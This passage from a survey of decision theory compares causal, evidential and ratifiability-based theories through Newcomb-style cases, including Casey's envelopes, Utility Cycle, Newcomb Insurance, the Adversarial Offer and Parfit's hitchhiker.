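If ε is one in a million, the prize is $1,000,000, c is worth $0.999999 to Casey, and d is worth $1. CDT therefore forbids c, although Casey knows that c contains a dollar and d contains nothing. Spencer's theory also forbids c, because d has the higher U-value now and would still have it if Casey chose d. The result doesn't depend on the narrow margin, since doubling the prize would make d worth $2. EDT and graded ratifiability also require d, so all four theories forbid Casey from taking the envelope he knows is better.

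The conflict arises because a person can know something without being certain of it. Casey's small doubt does not stop him from knowing that d is empty, but if the prize is large enough, the doubt affects what he should do.

### Denying that Casey knows

Spencer could keep his principle by denying that Casey knows which envelope is better, but he might then also have to deny that Amelia knows.

Some philosophers think that people cannot know or predict their own choices while deliberating. If so, neither Amelia nor Casey has the knowledge that the principle requires, and Spencer's argument and the objection to it both fail. Both are also open to doubts about whether anyone can know that a prediction is accurate, and whether people always know what they correctly deduce from what they know.

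Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath propose that a person knows something only if it is rational for her to act as if it were true. A causal theorist might infer that Casey does not know he will take c, because it would be irrational for him to act as if he will. (Fantl and McGrath exclude cases where the person controls whether the claim is true.) Gallow replies that a defender of graded ratifiability can make the same argument about Amelia. If everyone may use their own theory to decide who knows what, the principle cannot count against any of those theories.

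The causal theorist has a better defence if knowledge requires certainty. If Casey is certain that he will take c, d is worth nothing to him and CDT recommends c. In general, someone who is certain that an option is best gives no credence to any state in which it is not, so that option must have the highest U-value. Gallow replies that graded ratifiability also avoids the objection if knowledge requires certainty. If Amelia is certain that she will take a, her credence in taking b is 0, and her credences given b may be undefined, because the usual definition would divide by 0. The theory may then give her no advice. But a theory that has no advice for people who have made up their minds is defective. Amelia also knows her godfather's rule, so she can easily say what she would expect to find if she took b. On any account of conditional credence that allows for this, the theory again prohibits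 a. The drawback of requiring certainty is that the principle then applies to hardly anyone, since people are rarely certain of what they will do.

Spencer suggests that nobody can know x to be better than y if y has the higher U-value. This would separate the cases as he wants, because d has the higher U-value for Casey, while a has the higher U-value for Amelia when she is 80% sure of taking a. Gallow objects that this confuses what a person expects, in the everyday sense, with an average. Suppose you know that Grant is 6 feet tall, and you are 99.9% sure that Emilia is 5 feet tall, but there is a 0.1% chance that a growth ray has made her 2,000 feet tall. Her average height, weighted by your credences, is 0.999 × 5 + 0.001 × 2,000, or almost 7 feet. You can still know that Grant is taller, as long as there was no growth ray.

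The suggestion also makes knowledge depend on the size of a prize. If the godmother had offered half as much for d, c would have had the higher U-value and nothing would stop Casey from knowing that d is empty, even though his evidence about what he will do and about her accuracy would be the same. If a larger prize takes away only his knowledge that c is better, he can know all the premises of a simple deduction but be unable to know its conclusion. In *Ties*, Weatherson (2024) describes a related problem for theories that tie knowledge to a person's interests. Some natural versions imply that someone can know two things together without knowing one of them on its own.

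Insurance is a more ordinary example. Suppose a homeowner can pay $300 to insure a $500,000 house that has a 0.1% chance of burning down. Without insurance her expected loss is $500, so buying it is rational if each dollar matters equally to her. Yet if the house is not going to burn down, she may well know that, and so know she would be better off without the policy. Gallow concludes that it is not always rational to take the option you know to be best. Spencer has to say that whenever buying insurance is rational, the buyer does not know that she won't need it.

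### Permitting both envelopes

A defender of graded ratifiability could instead change the rule so that Amelia may take a. *Tournament decision theory* mentions such a change for a different self-reinforcing case. If the predictor foresaw that the agent would take box A, he put $10,000 in it. If he foresaw that she would take box B, he put $1,000 in it and paid $1,000,000 into her bank account. EDT recommends B, because taking B is evidence that she has received the million. Graded ratifiability recommends A, because A beats B by $10,000 on the supposition that she takes A, while B beats A by only $1,000 on the supposition that she takes B. CDT recommends A if her credence that she will take it is above one in eleven. Bassett discussed a similar case and thought that either choice was rational.

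The revised rule permits both options if both are ratifiable, and compares margins only if neither is. It lets Amelia take a and Casey take c, so in these two cases it fits Spencer's principle better than his own theory does. But it does not fit the principle when the homeowner knows that she will decline the insurance. The rule still requires her to buy it, because buying has the higher U-value on either supposition. The rule is also very lenient towards Casey. If d's prize were a hundred times larger, d would be worth $100 by his own credences, but he would still be free to take the dollar.

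### Imogen and a stronger principle

Gallow's last case concerns a stronger principle, that an agent may take an option she knows to be best whether or not she knows she will take it. In the case, Imogen must choose between envelopes i and j, and is certain that her fairy godfather predicted her choice correctly.

| | He predicted i | He predicted j |
|---|---|---|
| Take i | $0 | $2 |
| Take j | $10 | $1 |

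Unlike Amelia's decision, this one is self-frustrating. Suppose Imogen knows that she will take j. Then she knows that i contains $2 and j only $1, so by the stronger principle she may take i. Spencer's theory requires j, because neither option is ratifiable and j has the higher V-value (1 rather than 0). EDT and graded ratifiability also require j. CDT requires i if she is more than about 91% sure that she will take j, but it no longer requires i once she expects to take i.

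Spencer accepts that such cases refute the stronger principle. Gallow finds the two principles equally intuitive, and thinks that someone who has given up one loses little by giving up the other. But Spencer has a reason to treat them differently. If Imogen acted on her knowledge that i was better, she would lose that knowledge, because taking i would show her that j had contained $10. In their defence of two-boxing, Spencer and Wells had already required that the knowledge behind a choice survive the choice. Casey's case is a more serious problem for Spencer, because if Casey takes c, he will still know that c was the better envelope.

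## Three or more options, and cases where nothing seems permissible

Amelia, Casey and Imogen each had only two envelopes. With three options, an agent can have a settled preference within every pair and still have no favourite, because her preferences run in a circle. Gallow's *Escaping the Cycle* gives an example called *Utility Cycle*.

An agent must take one of three boxes, A, B or C. A predictor predicted which one she would take and left it empty. He put $100 in the next box and an invoice for $100 in the one after that, with A following C.

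| | He predicted A | He predicted B | He predicted C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take A | $0 | −$100 | $100 |
| Take B | $100 | $0 | −$100 |
| Take C | −$100 | $100 | $0 |

Whichever box she takes, there is an 80% chance that he predicted it and a 10% chance that he predicted each of the others. Let a, b and c be her credences that she will take A, B and C. Her credence that he predicted A is then 0.1 + 0.7a, and likewise 0.1 + 0.7b for B and 0.1 + 0.7c for C. The U-values are therefore 70(c − b) for box A, 70(a − c) for box B and 70(b − a) for box C.

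Suppose she is 60% confident that she will take A, 30% confident of B and 10% confident of C. The U-values of A, B and C are then −14, 35 and −21, so B looks best. But once she expects to take B, C looks best, and once she expects to take C, A looks best. She is in deliberative equilibrium only when she is one-third confident of each, which makes all three U-values 0. The V-values are 0 whatever she expects, so EDT permits her to take any box.

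Now suppose that someone removes C from the menu. The predictor may still have wrongly expected her to take it, but a and b must add up to 1, so:

U(A) = 70 × a − 70

U(B) = 70 × a

B is ahead by $70 however likely she thinks she is to take it. Unlike the man in Damascus, she has no reason to change her mind once she has chosen. Gallow notes that orthodox causal theorists and most of those who want to revise the theory agree that if one of two options has the higher U-value whichever she chooses, she must take it. By the same reasoning, she must take C if the choice is between B and C, and A if it is between C and A.

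### Two principles about menus

Gallow introduces the first principle with a joke attributed to the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser. A diner who can have steak or chicken asks for steak. When the waiter mentions that there is also fish, the diner switches to chicken. His behaviour violates the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, the principle that if X is impermissible in a choice between X and Y, adding Z to the menu does not make X permissible.

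CDT seems to put the agent in the diner's position. Each box is impermissible when the only alternative is the box that beats it. So if any box is permissible when all three are available, adding the third box has made an impermissible choice permissible.

Under the other principle, if an agent may pass over X in a choice between X, Y and Z, then she may also decline X when she can either take it now or choose between Y and Z later. Gallow calls this *normal-form extensive-form equivalence* and limits it to agents who are sure that they will stay rational, keep the same desires and learn nothing unexpected.

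Suppose the agent can take A now or choose between B and C later. She knows that she would choose C later, so her choice is between A and C, and CDT requires her to take A. If she can instead take B now or choose between A and C later, she knows that she would choose A later, so CDT requires her to take B. Now suppose she chooses among all three at once. If B is permissible, she may pass over A, so the principle allows her to decline A when it is offered first. If B is not permissible, she may pass over B, so the principle allows her to decline B when it is offered first. In either case the principle conflicts with CDT, which requires her to take A when it is offered first and B when it is offered first.

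### Paying $60 to switch

These preferences can cost her money. Suppose an assistant collects the box for her, and the prediction concerns the box the assistant finally takes. She asks for A. The assistant offers to bring B instead for $60, and rules out C. If a is now her credence that she will stick with A, then:

U(stick with A) = 70 × a − 70

U(switch to B) = 70 × a − 60

Switching is better by $10 whatever she expects, so she pays, even though she could have asked for B in the first place. Knowing about the offer in advance doesn't help if the assistant will also offer to exchange B for C and C for A, because she will then pay no matter which box she names. The boxes themselves break even on average, so she loses about $60 per round over many rounds.

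She will also pay to change the order of her options. Suppose A comes first unless she pays $60 to put B first. She always takes whichever box comes first, so paying gets her B instead of A, and B is worth $70 more to her. Yet she could have kept her money, declined A and then taken B.

Two-boxers usually explain why they end up with less money by saying that the predictor put less in front of them. Gallow accepts that this explanation doesn't work here, because someone indifferent between the boxes would refuse to pay and would end up with more money in exactly the same circumstances.

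Staying undecided about the first box may not help her either. In *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, Schwarz discusses the assistant's offer with Gallow and suggests that she should begin undecided, so that something other than rational choice determines which box she names. If the predictor cannot foresee how her indecision will end, his three predictions remain equally likely and no box is worth an extra $60. But if he can foresee it, Schwarz agrees that she has to pay, and he finds the case worrying.

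### Gallow's way out

Gallow keeps both principles but denies that they apply here, because adding an option can change how the old ones compare. A guest whose boss offers soda or beer might choose soda to avoid looking like a drinker. If the boss also offers whiskey, the guest might choose beer instead. The whiskey is not an irrelevant alternative, because it makes beer look moderate.

In Utility Cycle, adding C doesn't change what A and B would pay in any state, or how strongly each choice supports each prediction, but Gallow still thinks C is relevant. The agent would prefer A to C and C to B, which gives her a reason to prefer A to B that she lacked when those were the only boxes. He therefore counts a new option as irrelevant only if it creates no cycle of pairwise preferences with the old ones. On this view, the choice between A and B is not part of the choice between all three, so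 the principles do not connect the two choices.

He considers a simpler test, under which two decisions are comparable only if the agent has the same credences about what she will do in both. The principles would then almost never apply, since an agent who thinks she might take C cannot have the same credences when C is unavailable. She would also face a new decision whenever deliberation changed her expectations.

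Gallow's own test assumes that the pairwise preferences are rational, so it gives no reason to accept them to anyone who takes the cycle as evidence that they are irrational. The test also fails to justify all of orthodox CDT's menu effects. In another of Gallow's examples, one door pays $100 for certain, a second pays $101 if the predictor expected the agent to choose a third door and nothing otherwise, and the third costs her $100. The predictor is never wrong. If she is almost certain that she will choose the third door, CDT requires the second. If the third door is locked, CDT requires the first. The pairwise preferences contain no cycle that could justify this change, since the first door is preferred to both of the others and the second is preferred to the third.

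Redefining irrelevance also leaves the agent $60 poorer. Gallow accepts the loss as an "intrapersonal tragedy of the commons". Just as herders who each act sensibly can ruin a shared pasture, an agent's earlier and later selves can each choose rationally and still leave her worse off. She could avoid the loss if she could bind herself in advance. Some philosophers think that rationality already requires people to stick to good plans, but Gallow points out that either evidentialists or causal theorists can accept or reject that view. If he is right, causal theorists must also give up Ian Wells's argument against EDT, which relies on a sequence of choices that leaves evidentialists predictably poorer.

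### Later selves as voters

Briggs (2010), in *Decision-Theoretic Paradoxes as Voting Paradoxes*, compares choosing an option to holding an election. The candidates are the options, and the voters are the agent's possible future selves, one for each option she might take. Each evaluates the options with the credences she would have after her choice. In Utility Cycle they would vote as follows:

| Voter | U(A) | U(B) | U(C) | Order of preference |
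|---|---|---|---|---|
| The self who takes A | 0 | 70 | −70 | B, A, C |
| The self who takes B | −70 | 0 | 70 | C, B, A |
| The self who takes C | 70 | −70 | 0 | A, C, B |

Two of the three prefer B to A, two prefer C to B, and two prefer A to C. The Marquis de Condorcet found this pattern in majority voting in the eighteenth century. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains that no candidate in such an election beats or ties with every other.

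Decision theories differ in how they combine the ratings that an agent's possible future selves give each option. CDT averages the ratings, weighting each by the agent's credence that she will become that self. EDT scores each option only by the rating from the self who takes it.

Briggs argues that no decision rule can do everything we want, just as no voting rule can. *Tournament decision theory* states the two conditions that cannot be met together by a rule that ranks all the options:

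- If every later self rates X at least as highly as Y, and at least one rates it more highly, then X ranks above Y.
- How X ranks against Y depends only on the ratings given by the self who takes X and the self who takes Y.

Utility Cycle shows why the conditions conflict. The self who takes A and the self who takes B both prefer B to A. If the self who takes C agreed, the first condition would rank B above A. The second condition makes her opinion irrelevant, so B ranks above A even though she disagrees. The same argument ranks C above B and A above C, but no ranking can satisfy all three.

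EDT and benchmark theory meet only the second condition. EDT fails the first because it favors one box in Newcomb's problem, where both later selves rate two boxes higher. CDT meets the first as long as the agent gives every option some credence, but it violates the second because it counts every self's rating. Some voting paradoxes disappear if voters can report how strongly they prefer each candidate, but this one remains because the conditions already allow a rule to use the size of every rating and restrict only the final ranking.

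A stricter version of the second condition rules out almost every theory except EDT. Suppose the ranking of X and Y may depend only on how the self who takes X and the self who takes Y rate those two options. *Tournament decision theory* proves that the ranking must then depend only on how each self rates her own option, which is that option's V-value. The proof adds an option C that ties with A because the self who takes A and the self who takes C both rate A and C exactly alike. A and C must then compare in the same way with B. But the self who takes B may rate A and C very differently, and the selves who take A and C may rate B differently from each other, so none of those ratings can affect the ranking.

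The tournament approach avoids this result by not ranking all the options on a single scale. It compares them in pairs by graded ratifiability, and one version permits every member of the smallest group whose members all beat every option outside it. In Utility Cycle, that group contains all three boxes. This version still violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives as ordinarily understood, because each box would be impermissible if the only other option were the box that beats it. But adding an impermissible option never changes which of the others are permissible.

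Briggs thinks most decisions resemble unanimous elections. If the agent already knows everything her choice would reveal, as in the tickle defence, her possible selves have the same credences and vote the same way.

### Death's sister

In Utility Cycle, an agent can settle into being evenly undecided. Schwarz's *Decision problems without equilibria* describes a man who can't settle into indecision. Death is only 60% accurate at predicting which city the man will go to, but Death's sister is also watching and will kill him immediately if he ends up unsure what he will do.

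Let survival be worth 10 and death 0. If he decides on Aleppo, going there is worth 4 and staying in Damascus would be worth 6. If he decides on Damascus, the figures are reversed, so neither city is ratifiable. Indecision is not stable either, because he is certain to die if he stays undecided, which makes either city look better.

Gallow replied to Schwarz that a fixed-point theorem still guarantees an equilibrium if indecision is added as a third option that is always fatal. The equilibrium gives half the man's credence to each city and none to indecision. But a man with those credences is undecided, so the theory would both require and forbid the same state. Gallow concludes that indecision should not count as an option. Schwarz agrees, but thinks any theory that recommends indecision must still take its bad consequences into account.

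Someone who insists on ratifiability can say that the man faces a *rational dilemma*, in which every option is irrational. William Harper took this view of decisions like Utility Cycle, where it has the advantage of satisfying the independence of irrelevant alternatives: if no box is permissible, adding an option has not made any box permissible. In the man's case, though, the view calls both a 40% chance of survival and certain death irrational, and does not distinguish between them. Schwarz wants decision theory to provide instructions for building an ideal agent, and an agent has to do something even when no option is ratifiable.

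The ratifiability requirement might instead not apply when no option can meet it. Decision theory could then give no verdict, or it could be indeterminate whether each city is permitted. *Tournament decision theory* considers and rejects a more definite rule, which permits every option whenever none is ratifiable. This rule allows the man to go to either city, but it also allows Paul to press the psychopath button, no matter how unequal the risks are.

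Schwarz is tempted by a more selective answer, that the man may choose either city but may not stay undecided. Once he chooses a city, he will think that the other would have given him a 60% chance, but he knows that he would have thought the same about this one if he had chosen the other. That thought therefore gives him no reason to prefer either city, whereas he has a clear reason not to stay undecided, because indecision will kill him. This seems the best of the answers for Death's sister, although it means giving up the idea that a rational choice must look best to the person making it.

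It is harder to know how far to extend this permission. In Schwarz's *Dionysos in Damascus*, the man can go to Aleppo, Damascus or Homs. If he goes to Aleppo or Damascus and the god Dionysos predicted that he would go to that city, Dionysos will subject him to a somewhat unpleasant orgy there. If he goes to Homs, another god will torture him. Dionysos will release a gas that kills everyone in Aleppo and Damascus if he predicted that the man would go to Homs.

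| | He predicted Aleppo | He predicted Damascus | He predicted Homs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | −1 | 0 | −25 |
| Stay in Damascus | 0 | −1 | −25 |
| Go to Homs | −10 | −10 | −20 |

Homs is the only ratifiable option, so even if ratifiability is required only when some option is ratifiable, the man must still go there and be tortured. Schwarz can imagine a two-boxer defending this choice on the grounds that the gas is already prepared and it is just bad luck that Dionysos expected the man to be rational. But Schwarz is also drawn to the view that the man would be crazy to go. Gallow thinks he should choose Aleppo or Damascus. Supposing he goes to either one, that city beats Homs by at least 9, whereas supposing he goes to Homs, Homs beats the other two by only 5. If the gas were worth −30 instead of −25, Homs would beat them by 10 on that supposition, and Gallow would say he should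 go to Homs.

Schwarz also suggests assessing groups of options. If we suppose that the man goes to Aleppo or Damascus, those two cities are worth about −0.5 on average and Homs −10, so the pair is ratifiable even though neither city is. The man could pick the best ratifiable group and then choose within it. In the Frustrater, however, the same method selects the pair of boxes. If we suppose that the agent takes one of them, they are worth $50 on average, more than the $40 in the envelope, so the method requires her to take a box that is almost certainly empty.

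## Bets on what the predictor foresaw

According to CDT, each of the Frustrater's boxes is worth $50 to someone evenly divided between them, but as soon as she takes one, she thinks it is probably empty. The contents haven't changed, and she has learned only what she chose. She leaves that evidence out when she uses CDT to evaluate her options, but once she has acted, she uses it in every later decision. So she may accept a bet on the prediction before she acts that she would pay to get out of afterwards.

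The blog post *Dutch-Booking CDT* describes an agent who buys a bet of this kind, acts, and then sells the bet back at a loss. A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that guarantees a loss. The agent can foresee all this and still buy, as long as the bookmaker will make the second offer whether or not she accepts the first. In *Sequential Choice and the Agent's Perspective*, Ahmed attributes such losses to the idea that people have a special perspective on the acts they are considering that lets them ignore evidence any observer would use.

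### Newcomb Insurance

Ahmed's *Newcomb Insurance*, from his 2014 book, has two steps. First, the agent takes either the opaque box alone or both boxes, as in Newcomb's problem but with smaller sums. The clear box is empty, and the opaque box holds $100 if the predictor expected her to take it alone and nothing otherwise. She must then bet on whether he correctly predicted how many boxes she took, before she sees what is in the opaque box. Betting "right" wins $25 or loses $75, while betting "wrong" wins $75 or loses $25. She is almost certain that he foresaw her choice of boxes, but he makes no prediction about the bet.

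| | He predicted one box | He predicted both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet "right" | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet "wrong" | $75 | $75 |
| Both boxes, bet "right" | $25 | $25 |
| Both boxes, bet "wrong" | $175 | −$25 |

If the agent chooses the boxes and the bet together, as a single plan, dominance rules out betting "right". Taking both boxes and betting "wrong" is always $50 better than taking one and betting "right", and taking one box and betting "wrong" is always $50 better than taking both and betting "right". But if she chooses the boxes first and then the bet, she will bet "right", because by then she is almost certain that the predictor foresaw what she took, and that bet is favourable whenever he is more than 75% accurate.

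Let p be her credence that he predicted one box. If she is choosing a whole plan, she compares the two plans that bet "wrong":

U(one box, bet "wrong") = 75

U(both boxes, bet "wrong") = 175 × p − 25 × (1 − p) = 200 × p − 25

If she is choosing in two steps and foresees how she will bet, she compares the two that bet "right":

U(one box, bet "right") = 125 × p − 75 × (1 − p) = 200 × p − 75

U(both boxes, bet "right") = 25

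In each comparison the values are equal when p is one half. At any other value of p, the two comparisons give opposite advice. When p is above one half, she should take both boxes if she is choosing a plan, but one box if she is choosing in steps. Choosing a plan is self-frustrating, like the choice of a city in Damascus, while choosing boxes as a separate step is self-reinforcing, like Amelia's choice of envelope.

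Ahmed uses the case against a common argument for two-boxing, that nobody should choose an option when she knows that some particular alternative would leave her better off. He thinks that anyone who accepts this principle should also accept it for sequences of choices. A causal theorist who bets "right" violates the sequence version, and so does an evidentialist, since EDT recommends taking one box and betting "right". Ahmed accepts this, because he wants only to show that the principle gives CDT no advantage.

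Weirich (2015), in a review of Ahmed's *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, replies that an agent directly controls only the choice in front of her. She controls a sequence indirectly, through the choices that make it up, so a theory of rationality should assess those choices one at a time. Schwarz makes a similar reply in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*. Two prisoners who both confess would have done better if both had stayed silent, but neither could bring that about alone. Likewise, the agent cannot settle her later bet while choosing boxes.

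This answers Ahmed's argument about the principle, but Schwarz notes that a puzzle remains. Unlike the prisoners, who want different things, the agent wants the same money at both steps and gets no outside information between them. One might therefore expect that she could rationally carry out any plan she could rationally choose.

### A plan that is not rational to carry out

Schwarz tests this expectation by adding a fair coin, which the agent may use to decide how many boxes to take. The predictor always foresees whether she will toss it, but he can only guess how it will land. This gives her two more plans, with these average payoffs:

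| | He predicted one box | He predicted both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Toss the coin, bet "right" | $75 | −$25 |
| Toss the coin, bet "wrong" | $125 | $25 |

If she chooses a whole plan, the only ratifiable one is to toss the coin and bet "wrong". Supposing she does this, the two predictions are equally likely, so any plan with a "wrong" bet is worth $75 and any plan with a "right" bet is worth $25. She therefore has no reason to switch.

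If she chooses in two steps, she can settle on one box, certain that it holds $100 and that she will then bet "right", for a total of $125. Taking both boxes would leave her with $25, and tossing the coin would get her no more than $125. Taking both boxes is also ratifiable, but supposing she takes both, she expects only $25. Schwarz thinks that an agent with several ratifiable choices should choose the best one, so she should take one box and then bet "right", which means that she could not rationally carry out the only plan she could rationally choose.

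She is also better off being unable to plan. If she could commit to a bet at the first step, she would have to choose between plans, and her expected payoff would drop from $125 to $75. Whatever is in the opaque box, tossing the coin and betting "wrong" does at least as well as taking one box and betting "right". It pays the same $125 on average if the box is full, and $25 instead of −$75 if the box is empty. But the box is certain to be full for an agent who can settle on taking it alone, and only 50% likely to be full for an agent who has to toss a coin.

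Schwarz proves that this kind of mismatch usually has the same explanation: an agent's control over all her choices at once is a sign that she has worse options. The exceptions are unusual cases in which she does not know what she would choose later. A more permissive causal theorist, who allows any ratifiable choice, avoids the mismatch here because he lets her toss the coin and then bet "wrong".

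### A sure loss of fifty cents

Ahmed's *Psycho Insurance* turns the same structure into a guaranteed loss. The agent can press a button, which costs her $1 if the predictor expected her to press it and pays her $1 if he did not. She can then bet that he was right, winning $0.50 if he was and losing $1.50 if he was not.

| | He predicted pressing | He predicted not pressing |
|---|---|---|
| Press and bet | −$0.50 | −$0.50 |
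| Press, don't bet | −$1.00 | $1.00 |
| Don't press, bet | −$1.50 | $0.50 |
| Do neither | $0 | $0 |

She trusts the predictor, so she knows that she will take the bet. If c is her credence that he predicted pressing, then the U-value of pressing is −0.50 and that of not pressing is 0.50 − 2c. When c is above one half, she should press according to CDT, and she then loses fifty cents whatever he predicted. She would have lost nothing by neither taking the bet nor pressing.

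Schwarz, in *A dutch book against CDT?*, replies that c should not stay at its initial value, because the agent's credence about the prediction depends on what she expects to do. Once she concludes that not pressing is right, she will expect not to press. In that case she gains $0.50, the best of her stable outcomes. This again depends on Schwarz's rule of choosing the best ratifiable option. If she instead followed her inclinations, a c of 0.7 would lead her to press, which would raise c further.

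Schwarz also doubts that pressing is ratifiable. Suppose the agent has decided to press and asks what would happen if she didn't. She thinks the predictor would have failed to foresee this, so perhaps she would not bet that he was right. She would then break even, which is better than losing fifty cents. Schwarz considers this reasonable but not obvious, since it depends on what the agent would believe after making a choice she now expects not to make.

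### The adversarial offer

*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a case in which a causal theorist loses money on average by making only a single choice. In this case, the *Adversarial Offer*, a buyer may purchase one of two boxes for $1, or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box he predicted she would not buy. Both believe his prediction is 75% likely to be correct.

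Let p₁ and p₂ be the buyer's credences that he predicted she would buy box 1 and box 2, and p₀ her credence that he predicted she would buy neither. Box 1 is full if he predicted anything other than box 1, and likewise for box 2. So:

C(box 1 is full) + C(box 2 is full) = (p₀ + p₂) + (p₀ + p₁) = 1 + p₀

The two credences add up to at least 1, so at least one of them is 0.5 or more. For that box:

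U(buy) ≥ 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50

Declining is worth $0, so by CDT she should buy. But the box she buys is full only 25% of the time, so her average result is 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25. Once she has paid, she agrees with the seller that the box is worth less than its price.

The seller can profit at any accuracy above 50% if he chooses the right prize. For example, if he is right 55% of the time and puts $2.10 in the box he expects the buyer to leave, CDT still values one of the boxes at $1.05 or more, and the buyer loses about five cents on average.

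The two-boxer's usual excuse, that the predictor put more money in front of other people, does not help the buyer. She could have declined to buy, and people who decline take nothing from either box.

Schwarz, in *More troublesome sequential choices*, defends a version of the excuse for the $60 swaps in Gallow's Utility Cycle. He rejects Gallow's comparison with a tragedy of the commons because that requires people with conflicting aims, and the agent's earlier and later selves both want the largest total payoff. He blames the predictor instead. The predictor puts a $100 invoice in the box the agent names first if he expects her to swap, and leaves that box empty if he expects her to keep it.

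Oesterheld and Conitzer extend their offer to produce a sure loss. The seller makes his prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday he tells the buyer that he will cancel Tuesday's offer for $0.20. She knows that she will buy a box if he makes the offer, and on Monday she follows CDT in treating that purchase as an event to predict. She expects to lose $0.25 on the purchase, so she pays the $0.20. She could have kept her money by refusing both offers.

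The loss comes from what she will do on Tuesday. An evidentialist who knew that she would follow CDT on Tuesday would also pay on Monday. Spencer's Two Rooms relies on the same difference between present and future choices.

### Updating first, or refusing to deal

The agent in Psycho Insurance could avoid the loss by considering what her inclinations revealed, but this alone would not be enough for the buyer to avoid hers, because whatever credences she reaches, at least one box has a U-value of at least $0.50.

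Schwarz therefore adds his requirement that an option be ratifiable. Neither purchase is ratifiable, and neither is declining, since someone who settles on declining expects each box to contain $3. He concludes that she should stay undecided. If the seller cannot foresee how her indecision will end, she makes a profit on average and does better than an evidentialist, who declines. If the seller can foresee it, she has no stable state at all. Schwarz thinks declining is still better than buying in that case, but he gives no general rule that implies this. He also sees nothing wrong with her paying the $0.20 on Monday if she knows she is inclined to do something stupid on Tuesday.

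Oesterheld and Conitzer do not think a causal theorist can rely on being unpredictable. Most people follow patterns even in rock-paper-scissors, where being predictable helps their opponent win. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online program that had played about 2.2 million rounds by October 2020 and won 61% more often than it lost. If the buyer were a deterministic computer program, the seller could predict its choice by running a copy of it.

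CDT never strictly prefers tossing a coin to buying the better box, so a buyer who breaks ties in some other way remains predictable. The seller can also empty both boxes if he sees a coin. Tossing it to choose a box would then cost the buyer about $1, so under CDT she should choose without it.

Refusing to deal is more promising. The cautious rule for imprecise credences that favoured the Frustrater's envelope also favours declining here, as long as the buyer takes seriously some credences on which box 1 is probably empty and others on which box 2 is probably empty. She can then also keep her $0.20 on Monday.

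In exchange, she gives up the principle that a rational person always accepts at least one of two complementary bets, where one wins whenever the other loses. This principle holds under ordinary expected utility theory, and the seller exploits it. As in the Frustrater, she also needs a reason not to form a precise credence from what she knows about her own inclinations.

### Binding herself in advance

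If the buyer could choose a policy on Monday and be sure of following it, she would have no reason to pay the $0.20, since declining the offer is better than paying to avoid it. But she would still commit to buying a box, because the seller has already made his prediction and, under CDT, one of the boxes still has an expected gain of at least $0.50. If she could bind herself before Sunday, her commitment would influence his prediction, and under CDT committing to decline would then be better than committing to buy either box.

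People often can't bind themselves, so Oesterheld and Conitzer consider a revised theory on which an agent should follow whatever policy CDT would have committed her to before her first decision. They find that irrelevant decisions can then change what the theory recommends. Suppose someone decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, a predictor scans her brain on Friday, and she faces Newcomb's problem on Saturday. On Thursday CDT would have favoured committing to one box, so on the revised theory she should take one box on Saturday. If she had never had the peppermint decision to make, her first decision would have come after the scan, and she would have taken both boxes. It is also unclear what the theory should recommend if the buyer's spouse, who shares her bank account and beliefs, makes the decision on Monday.

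A causal theorist might accept the loss because people see their choices differently at different times. Oesterheld and Conitzer agree that this is sometimes a good defence. Before Newcomb's predictor examines her, a causal theorist would pay to commit herself to taking only one box. Afterwards she takes both, because she can no longer affect what the boxes contain. But she loses no such influence between Monday and Tuesday. Buying a box only changes from a future choice to a present one.

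The problem may not be special to CDT. *Evidence, causality, and sequential choice* (2024) argues that, under the assumptions about belief that make CDT and EDT look inconsistent over time, every theory that satisfies two attractive postulates has a similar defect. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain’t Evidentialists Rich?*, describes a sequence of choices in which EDT predictably does worse than CDT, and thinks that for almost any two theories, there are cases where the first does better and cases where the second does. Such cases weaken arguments from average winnings, but the single adversarial offer is harder to dismiss, because the buyer pays to enter a deal she could decline for free.

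### Neal's simulated participant

Another way to resist these arguments is to deny that the cases could arise. The statistician Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, thinks a real predictor could do well enough in the standard Newcomb problem by studying how similar people chose, but that this method would not work for Newcomb Insurance.

Neal's argument starts with someone who treats the boxes and the bet as a single plan. She has ruled out betting "right", and each of the two remaining plans makes the other look better. Neal imagines a screen that shows how many boxes she will take, a button that switches the number, and a hidden timer that eventually makes it final. She keeps switching, and soon realises that the outcome depends on when the timer happens to stop, so her choice is in effect a coin toss. At her equilibrium, she thinks the two predictions are equally likely,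 so if her final choice is independent of the prediction, the predictor has only an even chance of being right. But betting "right" is worthwhile only if the predictor is more than 75% accurate. Neal concludes that the predictor would have to simulate her thoughts in detail.

He assumes that such a simulation would be conscious and unable to tell itself from the real participant. An agent who knows this must allow that she may be the simulation, in which case her choice causes the prediction. Suppose that she gives this a credence of one half and cares only about what the real participant wins. If she expects her counterpart to take one box and bet "right", then:

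U(one box, bet "right") = 0.5 × 125 + 0.5 × 125 = 125

U(both boxes, bet "wrong") = 0.5 × 175 + 0.5 × (−75) = 50

Taking both boxes and betting "wrong" pays $175 if she is the real participant. If she is the simulation, it leaves the real participant with an empty box and a lost bet, so it no longer dominates taking one box and betting "right", which is now the only ratifiable plan. Being undecided between the two plans that bet "wrong" can also be an equilibrium, but it is worth only $87.50, and the slightest inclination to take one box and bet "right" would grow. Neal thinks she should choose the ratifiable plan, as EDT also recommends. When she comes to bet, she will have no reason to change her mind.

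Neal doubts that any simulation could be accurate enough to predict someone who wavers like this. But only people who choose a whole plan waver. Someone who chooses in two steps can settle on one box, and a predictor might foresee that by ordinary means. Neal accepts that this choice seems stable, but expects many participants to waver and thinks that a problem meant to test CDT cannot exclude them.

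He suggests, but does not try to prove, that the adversarial offer may be impossible for the same reason. Every purchase under that offer is unstable, even for someone who makes one choice at a time. But the seller can make money with any accuracy above one half, so the buyer is safe only if her wavering is as unpredictable as a fair coin. People who try to be that unpredictable at rock-paper-scissors usually fail.

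## Parfit's hitchhiker, transparent boxes and Bomb

The buyer in the adversarial offer would commit to declining if she could do so before the seller made his prediction. In *Parfit's hitchhiker*, from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), committing before the prediction can save the agent's life. A driver finds a woman stranded in a desert and will take her to the city only if he expects her to pay him when they get there. She has no money with her, and he cannot make her pay later, but he is very good at predicting what people will do.

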